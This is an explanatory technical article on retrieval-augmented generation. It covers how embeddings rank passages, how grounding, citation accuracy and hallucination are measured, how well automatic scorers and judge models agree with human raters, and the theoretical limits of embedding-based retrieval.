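# Embedding quality, grounding and source attribution in retrieval-augmented generation

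## How a retrieval-augmented system answers, and what it means for an answer to be grounded

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a computer system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Organisations use RAG to apply a language model to material that was not in its training data, such as internal records or recent regulations, and to let readers check an answer against its source. The search component is called the retriever, and the language model is called the generator. Knowledge the generator acquired in training, rather than from the retrieved text, is called its parametric knowledge.

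Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a text generator to a search index of Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks, and trained the generator together with the part of the retriever that encodes questions. Most systems now skip the joint training and paste the retrieved text into the prompt of a ready-made language model.

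### From question to answer

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how many days of unused leave she can carry into next year. The company has loaded its staff handbook into the system and has forgotten to take out the 2023 edition. Three passages matter:

- The current passage, from this year's edition: "Staff may carry over up to five days of unused annual leave."
- The booking passage, also from this year's edition: "Staff must give two weeks' notice before taking annual leave."
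- The old passage, from 2023: "Staff may carry over up to ten days of unused annual leave."

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts the documents into passages, which it will later search and cite. By default, OpenAI's file-search tool makes each passage 800 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and overlaps neighbouring passages by 400, so any stretch of up to 400 tokens appears whole in at least one passage. A passage can still lose context it needs. The handbook's year is on its title page, so the old passage, once separated from that page, doesn't show its age. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) put the page title in front of every Wikipedia passage they indexed, which is a simple fix when the title contains the missing information.

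An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding: a list of numbers, made so that texts judged related lie close together. The system stores the lists. When the question arrives it gets an embedding of the same length, and the system looks for the passages nearest to it. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when each is drawn as an arrow:

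cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q · p is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and |q| is the length of the arrow q, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question be (1, 2, 2), the current passage (2, 3, 6), the old passage (4, 4, 7) and the booking passage (6, 2, 3). For the current passage, the products add up to 2 + 6 + 12 = 20 and the lengths are 3 and 7, so the similarity is 20/21, or about 0.95. The similarity is 26/27, about 0.96, for the old passage and 16/21, about 0.76, for the booking passage, so the old rule ranks first. The numbers are invented, but the near-tie is realistic because the two carry-over rules differ by one word and nothing in the question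 favours "five" over "ten".

Embeddings can identify relevant text that word matching misses. In a toy example from OpenAI's developer guide, the most relevant sentence shares no words with the query but has a cosine similarity of 65%, while a sentence about eating a moon cake scores 28% despite a word overlap of 40%.

Many systems add a reranker, a second model that compares the question with each candidate passage more closely but is too slow to run on the whole collection. Wallat and colleagues fetched 30 passages per question with BM25, a keyword-ranking formula, reordered them with the reranker ColBERT v2 and kept five. OpenAI's tool runs both keyword and embedding search, reranks the results and passes on at most 20 passages by default. A reranker could place the current passage above the old one, but only if something in the text distinguishes them.

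Finally, the system places the surviving passages in the prompt, usually numbered, with the question and an instruction to answer from them and cite them. The generator then writes the answer and its citations. Some systems instead have the model write the answer first, then attach sources through a separate search. Wallat and colleagues point out that such citations cannot reflect how the model arrived at its answer. Newer "agentic" systems repeat this process several times. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that plans a chain of steps, sends each step to a database table or a text collection, and carries each result into the next.

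### Scoring the search

Recall@k is the share of the relevant passages that appear in the first k results. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, across questions, of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) adds up the graded relevance of the results, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides the sum by the same sum for the best possible ordering.

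Only the current passage answers the employee's question, and it ranks second. Recall@1 is therefore 0, recall@2 is 1, and the reciprocal rank is 1/2. If the passage answering a second question ranked first, the mean reciprocal rank over the two questions would be 0.75. When every question has exactly one labelled passage, recall@k averaged over the questions is the share of questions for which the passage known to hold the answer is among the k retrieved. Many experiments report this share as retrieval accuracy. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026), a test set of questions on criminal law, defines retrieval accuracy this way.

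These scores are only as good as the labels they are based on. If an annotator overlooked the edition year and marked the old passage as relevant too, the same ranking would have a reciprocal rank of 1. Labels can also be too narrow. Butler and Butler acknowledge that passages other than the labelled one may contain the answer, so a system can miss the labelled passage and still answer correctly. Recall@2 is also a perfect 1 in this example, even though the wrong rule comes first in the prompt.

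### Correct, grounded, cited, used

An answer is correct if it agrees with the reference answer, which is five days in this example. It is grounded if the passages given to the generator support every claim in it, whether or not the claims are true. The answer "ten days", citing the old passage, is grounded but wrong. An employee who checks the citation will find that the passage supports the answer, and she will lose five days of leave if she relies on it.

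In the opposite case, the answer is correct but ungrounded. This happens when the retriever returns only the booking passage and the generator still answers "five days", perhaps because five is a common allowance in the policies in its training data.

Choi and colleagues evaluated 16,800 answers that ten language models gave to questions about a simulated retail business. One judge model (a language model used as a grader) marked correctness, and another checked every claim against the retrieved evidence without seeing the reference answer. Of all the answers, 24.7% were supported but incorrect, and only 0.9% were correct but unsupported. Among the supported answers, 37% were incorrect, so support was a poor guide to correctness in this setting. Some of these incorrect responses may have declined to answer the question, and so made few claims that could be marked unsupported.

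The 0.9% comes from simulated retail records, which no model could have learned in training, so it is not a general rate. Models can learn facts from Wikipedia in training, and Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages rather than from memory, but on public facts parametric knowledge can plainly make up for a failed search.

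Butler and Butler class every answer that the passages don't support as an error, even if it is correct, because the reader cannot check it. Readers can use a source to find out that a conclusion is false, but without one they have to take even a true conclusion on trust. The rule is sensible for lawyers, who must show their authorities. It is rather strict for an employee who only wants to know how much leave she has, and a system tuned to satisfy it would still tell her "ten days".

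A citation can be wrong even when the answer is correct and grounded. Suppose all three passages are in the prompt and the generator answers "five days" but cites the booking passage. The current passage supports the answer, but the citation leads to a rule about notice periods. Linking a claim to a passage that would justify it is called support-based attribution, and the employee needs it to be right so that she can check the answer.

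Causal attribution is the separate question of whether the cited passage produced the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document is among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have drawn the answer from its training and then looked for a document that agreed. The output is the same in both cases. Similarly, in the handbook example, the answer "five days", citing the current passage, can be correct, grounded and properly cited even if the number came from what the generator learned in training about such policies. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the result "a misleading facade of credibility".

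If the passage supports the answer, whether the generator took "five" from the passage or from memory does not matter for the employee's current question. It matters when the handbook changes, because a generator that took the number from the passage will follow the new edition, while one that supplied it from memory may still answer "five".

A generator can also use a passage that doesn't support its answer. If it turned "two weeks' notice" in the booking passage into "you may carry over two weeks" and cited that passage, the citation would correctly identify the source of the error.

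### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Much of the literature reports its results as rates of hallucination, and the word has two meanings that correspond to different properties above. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces its history. In machine translation and summarisation, it meant output that the source text did not support, even if it was true. As people began asking language models questions without providing a source text, it came to mean false output. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, replies that he is fictional and has none. This reply is a hallucination only in the older sense.

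The difference between unsupported and false additions once mattered little in practice. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reported hallucinations, in the older sense, in more than 70% of one-sentence summaries by the systems of the time. Over 90% of the unsupported material those systems added was also false, so counting unsupported additions approximated the number of false ones reasonably well.

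A judge model told to look for unsupported content can flag many answers that are true. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people check 900 answers from three small language models for falsehoods, then had seven judge models grade the same answers under differently worded instructions. The human annotator found a falsehood in 51% of the 300 answers from one of the models, Mistral-7B. The judge GPT-5.4 flagged about 99% of those answers when told to look for unsupported content, and about 59% when told to look for contradictions and false specifics. That gap was extreme. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged about 54% and 52%, apparently because it applied the first instruction more leniently. Much of the excess came from true elaborations. When the researchers removed these from the answers, the share of true answers wrongly flagged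 in their test fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The study measured support against a short reference answer. Retrieved passages contain far more text and would support more of what a model adds, so the gap in a RAG system should usually be smaller.

Incorrect answers can also outnumber unsupported ones. In the retail study by Choi and colleagues, 57.1% of answers were incorrect and 33.3% were unsupported, so the reported hallucination rate would be much higher if "hallucination" meant a wrong answer than if it meant an unsupported one. The unsupported rate rises when the model adds true information from memory, while the incorrect rate rises when it faithfully repeats wrong or outdated passages.

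Papers also differ in what they call a hallucination, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows what was counted and against which text. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) count an answer if any claim in it is unsupported or contradicted, and under a strict version only if a claim is contradicted. For GPT-5 with an embedding retriever, on questions about European data-protection law, the first rate is 36.2% and the strict rate is 5.3%. The gap is suggestive at best, because several other systems have a strict rate higher than the loose one, which could not happen if both counted the same labels. In *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) include false answers, unsupported answers and answers that miss the question, so "ten days" would count even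 though a passage supports it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) would reserve the term for errors stated with confidence, a definition they found in only 35% of the recent papers they audited. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research products, notes that vendors may also use the term in their own way.

The employee's wrong answer raises three empirical questions. The first is how much the quality of the embeddings, which here ranked the old rule first, determines whether an answer is based on the right passages. The second is how to tell whether a cited passage supports an answer and whether it influenced that answer. The third is why a larger or newer generator, given the same three passages, does not always follow them more closely.

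## How source attribution is measured, and how well the measures agree with people

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turned the basic human test of support into a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s meets the standard if a typical hearer would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the source. AIS doesn't test which rule is in force, so the current handbook passage supports "five days" and the old passage supports "ten days".

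Many statements make sense only in context. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers that he was 25. Annotators have to judge the full meaning, which is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. They first see the conversation and the answer, without the source, and say whether they can understand everything in the answer. If they can, they then see the source and say whether it supports all of the information. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at first because annotators could otherwise use it to fill in what an unclear answer leaves out.

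Nine trained, full-time annotators applied the standard to conversational answers, news summaries and descriptions of tables, with five people rating each output. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether an output was supported in 88% to 92% of cases, depending on the dataset. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. The annotators agreed less with experts. When two of the paper's authors rated 50 conversational answers and 50 summaries, the annotators' alpha against them was 0.54 on the answers and 0.61 on the summaries. The experts were usually stricter. In one case, they rejected an answer that the annotators had accepted as supported, because it said that John Mayer had created a charitable fund while the matching sentence in the source called the founder just "Mayer".

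Trained people disagree on a noticeable minority of cases, so no automatic score can be expected to match their labels perfectly. Labeling by hand is also slow. Even with practice, these annotators averaged 73 seconds per conversational answer and 264 seconds per summary. Most studies of RAG systems therefore use automatic scores and check them against a smaller set of human labels.

### Citation recall and citation precision

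The most widely copied definitions for measuring citation quality automatically come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that their cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

Let C be the set of passages that a sentence s cites. Let φ(text, s) be 1 if the text entails s, meaning that s must be true if the text is, and 0 otherwise. Then:

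- recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all of C joined together, s) = 1; otherwise it is 0.
- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In words, c does not support the sentence alone, and the other citations support it without c.
- precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise it is 0.

Suppose the company's assistant gives the employee a four-sentence answer with five citations:

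| Sentence | Passages cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| You may carry over up to five days of unused leave. | current, booking | 1 | 1, 0 |
| You must give two weeks' notice before taking leave. | booking | 1 | 1 |
| The carry-over limit is five days and the notice period is two weeks. | current, booking | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Your manager must approve the dates. | none | 0 | – |

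Citation recall is 3/4, or 0.75, because the last sentence has no citation. Citation precision is 4/5, or 0.80, because the booking passage adds no support for the first sentence. The third sentence needs both of its passages for support, so both citations count toward precision.

The definition gives no credit for partial support. If the third sentence also stated that the limit rises after ten years' service, which neither passage mentions, its recall would fall to 0 and both its citations would lose credit. Recall for the whole answer would drop to 0.50 and precision to 0.40, although each passage still supports part of the sentence.

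Other evaluations would score the original answer differently. TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations at the US standards agency NIST, gives partial credit. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. To save money, assessors graded only the first passage that each sentence cited. Precision is the average grade of the graded citations, and recall is the sum of those grades divided by the number of sentences. The original answer would get 2.5/3, or 0.83, for precision and 2.5/4, or 0.63, for recall. If its first sentence listed the booking passage before the current one, precision would fall to 0.50, even though the answer would make the same claims and cite the same passages.

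A separate TREC track on multilingual reports has a stricter rule. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, count a sentence as supported only if each document it cites fully supports it on its own. Under that rule, only the second of the three cited sentences in the example would pass.

How citation precision is defined can change which model scores higher. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scores the same answers under ALCE's definition and under its own. In one set-up, GPT-3.5 scores 39.5% under ALCE's definition, while the small open model Llama 2 7B scores 61.6%. Under the paper's own definition, GPT-3.5 scores 72.3% and Llama 2 7B scores 70.3%.

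Whether a measure scores individual claims or whole answers matters as much as the scoring rule. Suppose each answer makes ten claims, and the passages support each claim with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all ten are supported is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. A system could therefore truthfully report that 95% of its claims are supported even though about 40% of its answers contain at least one unsupported claim.

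Errors are unlikely to be independent, so the share of fully supported answers can't be calculated from the share of supported claims alone. If 95% of claims are supported and each answer contains ten claims, the share of fully supported answers could be anywhere from 50%, if no answer has more than one unsupported claim, to 95%, if the unsupported claims all fall in as few answers as possible. The annotators in the AIS study judged each output as a whole, so one unsupported detail was enough to fail it. ALCE scores sentences, and other tools first split each sentence into separate claims. The resulting percentages are not comparable, even when they are all called support or faithfulness.

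### From word overlap to judge models

Each of these definitions requires a way to decide whether a text supports a claim. Word overlap takes the least computation. The Jaccard score divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the total number of distinct words across both. The claim "Staff may carry over up to five days of unused annual leave" scores 0.85 against the old passage, which contradicts it, because they share 11 of 13 distinct words. The paraphrase "You can keep five leave days" scores only 0.20 against the current passage, which supports it, because they share 3 of 15.

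Embedding similarity handles paraphrase better. But it measures how closely two texts are related, and a statement and its contradiction are closely related. In the handbook example, the same measure ranked the old passage first, so a grader that relied on it would tend to repeat the retriever's mistake. The finer-grained BERTScore computes an embedding for every token in both texts, pairs each token with its most similar counterpart in the other text, and averages the similarities.

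Entailment models, also called natural language inference (NLI) models, test more directly whether a source supports a statement. They are trained on pairs of texts labelled by whether the first implies the second. ALCE uses an 11-billion-parameter entailment model as its φ. Gao and colleagues found that it agreed with human labels 85.1% of the time on citation recall and 77.6% on citation precision. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the maximum possible value of that difference, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. Agreement is lower on precision because the model cannot detect partial support, which the human raters credited.

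Errors in the automatic score largely cancelled when averaged over many answers. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT's citation recall was 75.3% by the automatic score and 74.7% by human ratings. The two scores agreed less well once the system used the automatic one to choose its output. When Gao and colleagues sampled four answers per question and kept the one with the best automatic recall, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points and the human score by only 4.6. On a dataset of "how" and "why" questions, the gains were much closer, at 10.2 and 8.9 points. When a developer tunes a system against a support score, some of the improvement is likely to be an artefact of the scorer.

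Purpose-built checkers are models trained to compare claims with documents. MiniCheck, one of the best known, was trained on examples of unsupported claims that its developers generated with GPT-4. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of it on meeting summaries, checking each summary first as a whole and then claim by claim. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which averages a checker's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. The smaller version, with 355 million parameters, scored 54.4% on whole summaries and 67.6% claim by claim. The larger version, with 7 billion, scored slightly higher on whole summaries (78.8%) than claim by claim (76.9%).

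A judge model needs no special training and can follow a detailed written rule. However, it costs far more per claim than a small checker and may grade the same claim differently on a second run.

### Eight scorers on five datasets

Researchers often pick one of these scorers because it did well elsewhere. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested whether such results transfer. They ran eight scorers on 1,610 items from AttributionBench, which combines four datasets of sentences from generated answers, each with its cited evidence and a human label for whether the evidence supports it. They also used 2,150 items from HAGRID, an independent set of long answers that cite short quotations.

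The scorers were compared by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. If two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.4 and two unsupported ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the supported claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.50 on average. AUROC is convenient for comparing scorers because it needs no cut-off between "supported" and "unsupported", but anyone who uses a scorer in practice still has to choose a cut-off.

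| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.752 |
| Embeddings (MiniLM) | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.608 | 0.719 |
| Embeddings (MPNet) | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.618 | 0.750 |
| Overlap and MiniLM combined | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.603 | 0.722 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.909 | 0.838 | 0.569 | 0.793 |
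| Entailment (MNLI) | 0.904 | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 | 0.800 |
| Entailment (FEVER) | 0.897 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.608 | 0.787 |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 | 0.791 |

The entailment model trained on MNLI, a general collection of text pairs, scores 0.904 on the short claims of AttributedQA, the best of the eight measures. On the long-form answers of LFQA it scores 0.531, barely better than chance, while BERTScore reaches 0.909. Validating the MNLI model on short factual answers therefore doesn't show that it can grade long explanations.

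The length of the evidence seems to matter more than the length of the answer. LFQA's evidence averages 321 words, compared with 103 for AttributedQA. HAGRID's answers are also long, but its quotations are short, and the MNLI model is again the best there. Length doesn't explain everything, though. On evidence of similar length, the MNLI model scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA, and doubling the model's input limit did not help on LFQA. Nor do all entailment models fail on LFQA, since the one trained on FEVER, a fact-checking collection, scores 0.720 there.

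Ding and colleagues measure the loss from choosing the wrong scorer as regret, which is the AUROC of the best scorer on a dataset minus the AUROC of the scorer used. Across the four AttributionBench datasets, MiniCheck has the lowest mean regret of the eight scorers, at 0.044. It is not the best scorer on any of the four, but its AUROC is never more than about 0.06 below the best.

They then tested the intuitive rule of scoring a new dataset with whichever scorer has the best average on the datasets already labelled. They held out each of the four datasets in turn. With AttributedQA held out, the rule selects BERTScore, and the regret is 0.212. With LFQA held out, it selects the MNLI model, and the regret is 0.378. In the other two cases it selects MiniCheck, and the regret is about 0.05 each time. The mean regret is 0.172, roughly four times that of using MiniCheck throughout.

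Four held-out datasets are few, and more than half of the total regret comes from LFQA alone. Nobody could have known in advance that MiniCheck was the right scorer to use throughout. Still, a second test suggests that it is a sensible default. On eight further datasets, with 7,336 items, four different scorers came first at least once, but MiniCheck did so four times and had a mean regret of only 0.015. The paper's main conclusion, that no scorer transfers, depends on the strict requirement that a scorer come within the statistical uncertainty of the best one on every dataset, and MiniCheck passes if a loss of up to 0.10 is acceptable.

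ExpertQA is harder, because none of the eight scorers does well on it. The best reaches 0.618, and three other scorers did no better.

### Judge models against people

Ding and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to grade support on a scale from 0 to 1. Its AUROC was 0.918 on AttributedQA, 0.878 on LFQA, 0.794 on Stanford-GenSearch and 0.731 on ExpertQA. It avoided the collapse on LFQA and did much better than any automatic scorer on ExpertQA, though BERTScore did better on the other two long-answer sets. The comparison is rough, since the judge cost about 100 times as much and 72 of its 480 gradings yielded no usable score. It was also given at most 1,500 characters of evidence, probably less than the average LFQA item contains, so its LFQA result may understate its ability.

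In a separate check on 160 items, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47 for each model). Two judge models can evidently share the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Some of the human labels may also be wrong.

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors in grading how well passages supported sentences in answers from 45 TREC systems. On the 6,742 sentence-passage pairs that the assessors judged without help, the two gave the same grade 56% of the time. Given how often each used the three grades, chance would produce about 34% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors.

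On another set of topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The different topics may explain some of the rise, but people probably also hesitate to overrule a grade they have already seen. Human labels made this way are therefore weaker evidence that a judge model works.

To find out who was right, another person graded 537 of the disputed pairs from scratch. On the pairs from the unaided condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. Assessors had overlooked statements in the middle of a passage, or had apparently relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o had sometimes missed the end of a sentence, or given partial credit to a passage that only shared the theme. The results show that a mismatch with a human label is not always the model's mistake, but one extra reader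 is limited evidence, and the test covers only pairs on which GPT-4o and the original assessor had disagreed.

The RAGTIME organisers needed 25,032 judgements of support, but an error in distributing the work left 7,961 of them undone, so Lawrie and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to make the rest. On 1,000 pairs that people had already judged, the model had a precision of 0.815 and a recall of 0.814. The organisers agreed with the assessors to a similar degree when they rechecked a small sample of the assessors' work.

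Language models agree with human assessors much better on the ranking of whole systems than on single grades. In the 2024 track, Kendall's tau between the system rankings from GPT-4o's scores and those from the assessors' scores was above 0.79. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B, which ranked systems much as the assessors did, with more scatter on individual questions.

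A judge that is equally lenient towards every system can still rank them correctly, but its percentages will be too high and its verdict on any one answer may well be wrong. An employee deciding whether to trust "five days" needs the verdict on that particular answer to be right.

FaithBench contains 750 summaries that ten language models wrote of 75 articles. It focuses on difficult cases, using articles whose summaries existing detectors disagreed about most, so scores on it understate how well the detectors do on ordinary text. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, tested a range of scorers on it. OpenAI's o3-mini did best among the judge models working from instructions alone, with a balanced accuracy of 68.8%. GPT-4o had the best average across all four datasets in their comparison, at 77.4%.

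Before an LLM judge grades a summary, FaithJudge gives it the other nine summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 68.8% to 84.0%. The method works only for articles whose summaries people have already annotated, so it suits a fixed benchmark but not a live system that answers new questions.

The 84.0% also leaves out 151 summaries in which the annotators found only harmless or doubtful additions. In 84 of these, the worst fault was "benign" information, which is missing from the article but consistent with general knowledge. When asked to sort summaries into consistent, benign and unwanted, the judge labelled only 10 of the 84 as benign, and called 51 consistent and 23 unwanted. The examples made the judge better at finding clear errors but did not enable it to tell true additions from false ones.

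Companies that build RAG systems often take their scores from ready-made software libraries. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) tested scores from four of these libraries (Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik) on a telecommunications company's assistant, using 96 questions in French. Two colleagues rated each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy and relevance, and their ratings correlated at 0.85. The libraries' faithfulness and hallucination scores correlated only weakly with these ratings, which shows that a team can't use a faithfulness score as a stand-in for answer quality. The result doesn't show that the scores measure support badly, because the raters were not judging support.

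Brabant's results also show how a high correlation can mislead. One RAGChecker score, meant to measure retrieval, correlated at nearly 0.7 with the ratings of the final answers. The correlation was about half as high for the share of relevant words that the retriever had found. Brabant doubts that retrieval quality explains the higher correlation. A score that only detected easy questions would also correlate with the ratings, since easy questions get better answers, but it would give every system the same mark. Testing at least two systems on the same questions would help to expose such a score, but this experiment tested only one.

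### Support without truth or use

Even a perfect support score would not show whether the source is true. The outdated answer "ten days", cited to the old passage, scores 1 on both citation recall and citation precision. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude the truth of the source and recommend a separate measure of source quality.

Citation scores measure whether a source supports an answer, which doesn't establish that the model used the source. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the ASQA questions without any passages, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Citation recall was 26.7%, so more than a quarter of the sentences were fully supported by passages that could not have influenced them. In the AIS study, when models saw a conversation but not the source document, the document still supported 22% to 25% of the answers that annotators could understand. Systems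 that did receive the passages score much higher, 73.6% in ChatGPT's case, but these scores don't separate the sentences that came from the passages from those the model would have written anyway. Testing causal attribution requires changing the passage or the model's internal processing and observing whether the answer changes too.

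## What theory says about the limits of embeddings and the spread of their errors

A support score measures how well an answer is supported by whatever passages the generator received. In most RAG systems, an embedding model selects those passages, and it was trained without testing whether a generator could answer from them.

### What training rewards

Developers usually train an embedding model on pairs, each made up of a question and a passage that someone judged relevant to it. The model has to score that passage above a set of other passages, called negatives, which are often just the right passages for other questions in the same batch. This is contrastive training, and its usual loss function is InfoNCE:

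L = −log [ e^(s(q, p⁺)/t) / ( e^(s(q, p⁺)/t) + Σ e^(s(q, p⁻)/t) ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity, q is the question, p⁺ is the right passage, and the sum runs over the negatives p⁻. The temperature t is a small constant that sets how much a difference in similarity counts. The fraction in square brackets acts as the probability of picking the right passage from the candidates, and training adjusts the model to raise it.

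The handbook similarities show that the loss can be low even when the old passage would outrank the current one in use. The question about leave scored 0.952 against the current passage, 0.762 against the booking passage and 0.963 against the old one. With t = 0.05 and the booking passage as the only negative, the fraction is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02, so training would barely change the model. Adding the old passage to the negatives lowers the fraction to 0.44 and raises the loss to 0.81.

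Randomly chosen negatives are mostly about other subjects, so a model can reject them by recognising the topic. A passage saying that staff may *not* carry over leave shares its topic and nearly all its words with one saying that they may. The same is true of passages that differ only in saying "five days" or "ten days", or in giving the 2023 rules or this year's. A page that contains the question "How many days can I carry over?" but only refers the reader to the personnel office may resemble a user's question more than the rule does. Embeddings can record such differences, and developers teach them by adding "hard" negatives, which are close to the question but wrong, though this works only for the distinctions those negatives contain.

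Code search gives a cleaner test because a program either works or doesn't. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) scores embedding models by whether the code they retrieve is functionally correct. The best model ranked working code first for only 33% of 939 queries but had some in its top ten for every query. Passing all ten results to the generator would therefore have included working code for every query, but the generator would still have had to identify it.

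The top of the ranking is also fragile. In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) stored models' numbers with fewer bits, a common way to save memory. Models that kept their accuracy at classification still changed 14% to 46% of their top search results. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which compares the right passage only with sampled negatives, so it does nothing to separate the first result from the second. The top result is guaranteed to stay first only if its lead exceeds twice the largest rounding error. The old handbook passage leads by about 0.011, so an error of 0.006 in each score could reverse the order, which in this case would happen to improve the ranking.

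Pages that mix topics cause a different problem, because one embedding has to represent everything on the page. In *Investigating the Robustness of Embedding Models on Noisy Input Texts*, Dinzinger, Caspari and colleagues (2025) padded 41,371 short web passages with text from other pages, keeping the answer word for word in every version. For the small model BGE, nDCG over the first ten results was 77.7% on the bare passages. When the passage was in the middle of a 500-token document, the score fell to 62.5% with padding from pages on a related subject and 2.3% with padding from random pages. GTE Qwen2 7B, which has over 200 times as many parameters, fell from 83.0% to 77.4% and 13.3% respectively. With unrelated padding, BGE scored higher when the passage came first (25.0%) than when it was in the middle.

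The obvious remedy is to split documents into passages, but a fixed-length passage can still contain the end of one topic and the start of the next. Dinzinger and colleagues found that more elaborate splitting methods did worse than fixed-length splitting in several cases.

### A high similarity is not a sign of good retrieval

The InfoNCE loss depends only on the differences between a question's similarity scores. Adding 0.1 to all of them multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction inside the loss by the same factor, so the loss doesn't change. Two models can therefore rank passages identically while one gives scores around 0.5 and the other around 0.8.

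*A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) compared three embedding models of similar size on 200 questions about Cambodian telecommunications documents split into more than 7,000 passages.

| Embedding model | Mean similarity of top result | Right passage in top 3 | Right file in top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jina v3 | 0.759 | 13.5% | 48.5% |
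| BGE-M3 | 0.704 | 28.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.686 | 17.5% | 52.5% |

Jina v3 had the highest similarity scores but found the right passage least often, less than half as often as BGE-M3. Choosing among the three embedders by similarity score would therefore have meant choosing the worst one. Within a single model, a higher score may still mean a better match, but this comparison doesn't test that. All three found the right file far more often than the right passage, as one would expect if they had learned topics better than answers.

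### What a fixed number of dimensions can represent

Better training data might fix some of these faults. But *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) argues that for embeddings of a fixed length, some sets of documents can never be the top results for any question, however the model is trained.

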